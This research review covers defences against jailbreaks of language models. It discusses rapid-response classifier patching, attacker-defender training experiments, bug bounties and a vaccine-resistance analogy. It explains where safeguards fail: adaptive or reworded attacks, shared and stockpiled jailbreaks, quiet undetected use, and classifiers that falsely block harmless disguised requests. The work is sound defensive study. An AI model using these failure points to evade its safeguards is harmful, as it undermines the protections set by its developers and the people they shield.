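Changing models often means settling for a less capable one. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 allow help with developing exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. An attacker who wants only modest help can use a model like Kimi K3 and avoid stronger safeguards, but one who needs the later steps still has a reason to jailbreak a more capable model.

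This would lead people with simple aims to move to weak models, while those still attacking the strong ones would tend to be skilled and determined. A developer with good safeguards might then see fewer attacks but a higher success rate among them, and could wrongly conclude that the safeguards were failing. The number of blocked attacks would also exaggerate how much harm the safeguards had prevented, since some of the blocked attackers would have got their answers elsewhere.

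Gleave expects misuse to move away from closed models as they improve. If every American developer adopted the best available safeguards, he thinks the remaining misuse would shift to open-weight models, most of which come from China. That is plausible, but the evidence so far shows only that attackers could move, not how many do. Developers could find out by pooling their records. If one company tightened its safeguards and attempts using the same techniques soon rose on other companies' models, attackers would probably have moved.

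## Can defenders find the next attacks before attackers do?

Attackers can plan and share in ways that cells can't, but safeguards are also more adaptable than drugs. A developer can retrain a classifier on every jailbreak it discovers, and the retrained classifier may then block attacks that weren't in its training data.

A patch that blocks a whole family of attacks forces attackers to find another family, but defenders can get ahead of them only if training on known families also blocks unknown ones.

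### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much defenders can learn from a single successful attack. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, each with a classifier that read incoming requests. For each kind, they gave a language model one successful example and had it write 1,000 imitations that made other harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless conversations.

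The success rate for attacks of the same six kinds fell by 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions, which the team tested to simulate attackers who adapt a jailbreak after a patch. When the team retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still worked across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier had all the imitations.

A simpler defence that looked for telltale text patterns also did well against the original attacks but much worse against the altered ones. A developer who tests a patch only on the reported jailbreak could therefore pick the wrong defence.

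The gap between the 240-fold and 15-fold reductions also affects selection. If the original and altered versions had both worked half the time before the patch, then after it the original would work about once in 480 tries and the altered version about once in 30. Attackers who copied what worked would soon switch to altered versions.

The altered versions all belonged to the same six kinds of attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch protects against a new kind. False refusals rose only slightly, but the team measured them on WildChat, which also supplied the harmless conversations for training.

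The models in this experiment are now old, but developers still work much the same way. Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 did about as well against the reported technique as the retrained classifier did against unaltered attacks, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Defenders need at least one real attack to build this kind of patch, so somebody has to succeed first. Researchers have tried to avoid this by having one AI system invent attacks while another learns to stop them.

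In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with a defender model that already had strong safeguards. An attacker model learned from summaries of ten papers on jailbreaks, revised its failed attempts and trained on its successful ones. The defender then learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. The team ran two rounds and measured three groups of attacks separately.

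| Attacks | Original defender | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five jailbreaks from the papers the attacker learned from | 15.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| New attacks by the latest attacker model | 73% | 9% | 7% |
| Five published attacks kept out of training | 20.75% | 19.45% | 7.85% |

The middle row gives the share of 100 new requests on which at least one of eight attempts worked. The attacks were new, but they came from the same attacker that supplied the training examples. The drop from 9% to 7% is only two requests, which could easily be chance.

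The bottom row, which shows the outside attacks, is the best test of generalisation. After one round, the defender stopped almost every attack in the top row, but the outside attacks still worked nearly as well as before. Most of the later improvement was against one attack, whose success rate fell from 100% to 96% and then to 38%. The other four had rarely or never worked on the original defender, so there was little room for improvement against them.

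The experiment also shows selection among attacks. Role-play and fiction made up about a quarter of the successful attacks on the original defender, more than any other group. After the defender's first retraining, their share fell below 5%, and technical and indirect phrasings became the largest groups. Similar phrasings had already been common in the first round. As in the replicator equation, existing alternatives replaced the most common approach when it stopped working, although here the researchers imposed the selection.

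### A longer contest

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from *RedDarwin*, ran more rounds and trained a classifier instead of changing the protected model. Its automated attacker expanded its collection from 50 techniques to 200, some from public sources and some made by altering or combining others. The classifier trained for 20 rounds on its latest mistakes, along with many harmless requests.

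The team kept some attack families out of the whole process, defining a family by how an attack works rather than how it is worded. Attacks from these families got past an early version of the classifier 54% of the time and the final version 26% of the time. The final rate was 49% when the attacker kept only its original 50 techniques, and 38% when it added techniques without feedback from the current classifier.

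This is fairly good evidence that training on a wide variety of attacks helps against families missing from the classifier's training data, but the gain is modest. If each try were independent, an attacker would need about four tries on average instead of two, and would have a 78% chance of succeeding within five. The team also fixed the test attacks in advance, so the attacks couldn't adapt to the classifier.

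Attacks that adapt can succeed much more often. The same automated attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests against defenders from two earlier projects that had also trained an attacker and a defender together. One was the defender that Wang and colleagues released. Their own attacker had succeeded against it on only 7% of requests.

The two tests used different requests, and the newer attacker had up to 60 tries per request instead of eight. But the extra tries alone would raise 7% to about 42% at most. The defender had probably learned to resist its training partner much better than to resist attackers in general.

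The project also shows how retraining can cause false refusals. The final classifier accepted nearly all ordinary exam-style questions but blocked one in five harmless requests from a set designed to resemble harmful ones. When Qi and colleagues left disguised harmless requests out of the training data, it blocked two in five. If disguises appear only in the attacks used for training, a classifier may learn to block any disguised request, including harmless ones.

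### Why simulated attacks are a poor sample

These experiments protect against real attackers only as far as the simulated attacks resemble real ones. The resemblance may be weak, partly because both simulated attackers learned largely from public sources. Private jailbreaks may work for reasons that nobody has published.

The test used to select simulated attacks can also distort the sample. Qi and colleagues kept a new technique only if it worked on at least 80% of requests against a small, freely available model. An elaborate code that only a much stronger model can read would fail that test, even if it were dangerous in practice. The techniques that passed also worked on far larger commercial models, so the sample is useful, but it probably leaves out attacks that work only on more capable models.

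A weak simulated attacker can also make a defence look strong. Wang and colleagues first used an ordinary small model as their attacker, and it succeeded on only 8% of requests after one round. A larger model trained to reason reached 73% against the same defender.

Many tests also use attacks that weren't developed against the new defence. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on two kinds of attack and tested it on five. On one small model, the guard cut attack success rates from 40–59% to at most 8.1%, even for the three kinds it hadn't been trained on. But for this test the team created the attacks against the undefended model and then replayed them with the guard in place, so the test resembles the first day after a patch, before attackers have had time to respond.

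The earlier formula for random search implies that a developer who found and blocked 90% of working techniques would make a new one ten times as hard to find. But the remaining tenth would be the techniques that the simulation is worst at finding, and people may be quite good at finding those.

### What bounties and outside testers add

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, so it samples from human attackers instead of simulated ones. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge in which 339 people held more than 300,000 chats. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000. One of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, which probably no one would have found in a challenge a tenth the size.

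The people who enter may still differ from the attackers a developer worries about. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the company's programme for biology jailbreaks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply, describe their experience and sign a confidentiality agreement. These rules keep dangerous techniques from spreading but exclude people who want to stay anonymous, as many capable attackers do. Peng and colleagues point out that fast patching works best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

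Bounties also cover some companies far better than others. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that Anthropic paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, while Google's programme excluded jailbreaks and DeepSeek had no programme. Public contests fill part of the gap. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies.

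A developer could use a bounty to estimate how many attack families its simulation misses. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose a simulated attacker finds 30 attack families and bounty hunters independently find 20, including 10 that the simulation also found. The simulation found half of the hunters' families, so it probably found about half of all families. The total would then be about 60, and since the two searches found 40 between them, about 20 would remain undiscovered.

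The true number would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy families and miss the hard ones. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for jailbreaks, but any developer with both kinds of results could make one.

Outside testers can also compare companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already have defences against. The companies behind these weaker models can therefore start by adopting those defences, which would be a large improvement and wouldn't require predicting new attacks.

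### Why vaccines last longer than drugs

Doctors usually give cancer drugs when a tumour already contains billions of cells. Safeguards that a developer tests and strengthens before release may be more like vaccines, which pathogens rarely evolve to resist.

*Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) compares vaccines with drugs for infections. Six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it, whereas most human vaccines have kept working for decades.

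They give two main reasons. A vaccine prepares the immune system before infection, so the microbe rarely multiplies enough to produce many mutants or to spread. The immune system also attacks many targets at once, while a drug often blocks a single step in a microbe's chemistry. After a tetanus booster, for example, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin.

Timing matters even when the drug is the same. HIV routinely becomes resistant to the drug zidovudine in infected patients, but health workers who took it soon after exposure cut their risk of infection to one-fifth.

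The vaccines that failed lacked at least one of these advantages. The hepatitis B vaccine mainly targets one small site on the virus, and any of several single mutations can change that site. A vaccine for farmed fish had many targets, but single mutations in one bacterial pathway let the bacteria escape, much as one bypass can defeat several safeguard layers that share a weakness. Vaccines for Marek's disease kept chickens healthy but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved to overcome two generations of vaccines.

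Pre-release testing can largely meet the condition about multiple targets. Before release, a developer can train on many attack families and check that no single technique defeats every layer. The layers will still share some weaknesses, but the developer can look for those and fix them.

A developer can't meet the condition about timing, because even if it acts before anyone attacks the new model, people have already built up a large stock of jailbreaks on older and weaker ones. Attackers can also keep a blocked attack and try variations of it. A safeguard that refuses requests but never bans anyone therefore prevents the immediate harm while letting attackers practise, which makes it similar to the Marek's disease vaccines.

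Another gap in the comparison is that a vaccine may cover only some strains of a microbe, and the others then become more common. Kennedy and Read exclude these cases from their argument because the vaccine still works against the strains it targets. But something very similar happened in the 2025 experiment, when role-play stopped working and other existing approaches replaced it. The reasons vaccines keep working despite new mutations don't explain how to prevent this kind of replacement.

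Kennedy and Read (2020), in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, therefore add the condition that a lasting vaccine must protect against every strain in circulation. Developers can't be sure their safeguards meet this condition either, because they don't know which jailbreaks people are keeping secret.

COVID-19 later showed how much these conditions matter. Having many targets may not be enough if the virus keeps spreading. Researchers isolated hundreds of antibodies against the virus, but within a few years it had evolved resistance to nearly all of them, according to *Clonal interference and changing selective pressures shape the escape of SARS-CoV-2*. The model in *Vaccines Alone Cannot Slow the Evolution of SARS-CoV-2* suggests that vaccines that only modestly reduce transmission can still favour mutants that evade immunity.

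Developers could adapt a check that Kennedy and Read proposed for vaccine trials, which is to compare viruses from vaccinated and unvaccinated people who fall ill. A consistent difference would reveal strains that the vaccine favours. Developers could look for a similar difference by running saved attacks against a patched system, as proposed earlier. The attack families that make up a larger share of successes after the patch than before it are the most likely to spread after release.

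### Can defenders win if attackers adapt?

Published defences have a poor record against attackers who study them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew how their system learned from attacks might design new attacks to exploit it. They also note that researchers made limited progress in about a decade of trying to protect image-recognition systems from deliberately misleading pictures.

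This is a strong reason to doubt that any amount of pre-release training will stop every attack. But a defence can still be useful if it makes each new jailbreak take longer to find. A simple model combines search time with patching speed.

Suppose an attacker starts searching for a new jailbreak whenever the developer blocks the last one. If the attacker takes *a* days to find one and the developer takes *d* days to notice and block it, the attacker has a working jailbreak for a fraction *d* ÷ (*a* + *d*) of the time.

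| Time to find a new jailbreak | Developer blocks it in 21 days | Developer blocks it in 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 50% |
| 40 days | 34% | 2% |

The 21 days roughly match the Fable 5 patch, and the difference between the rows matches the 40-fold rise in search time that the UK AI Security Institute measured between two systems. Faster patching and longer searches together remove nearly all of the attacker's access, but neither is enough alone. Generalisation matters because a patch that also blocks altered versions of a jailbreak makes the attacker start a new search instead of spending an afternoon rewording the old one.

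The model overstates defenders' chances against attackers who work together or keep spare jailbreaks. If 40 people each need 40 days to find a jailbreak and they share what they find, the group will find about one a day. An attacker who keeps searching while the current jailbreak still works may have another ready when the patch arrives. Developers may also take much longer to notice a jailbreak that someone uses quietly.

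The value of a longer search also depends on what the attacker wants. Peng and colleagues argue that fast patching works best when misuse requires many exchanges over a long period, because the developer has time to step in before much harm occurs. Someone who needs months of help with a weapon would struggle with access 2% of the time, but someone who needs a single working exploit might not.
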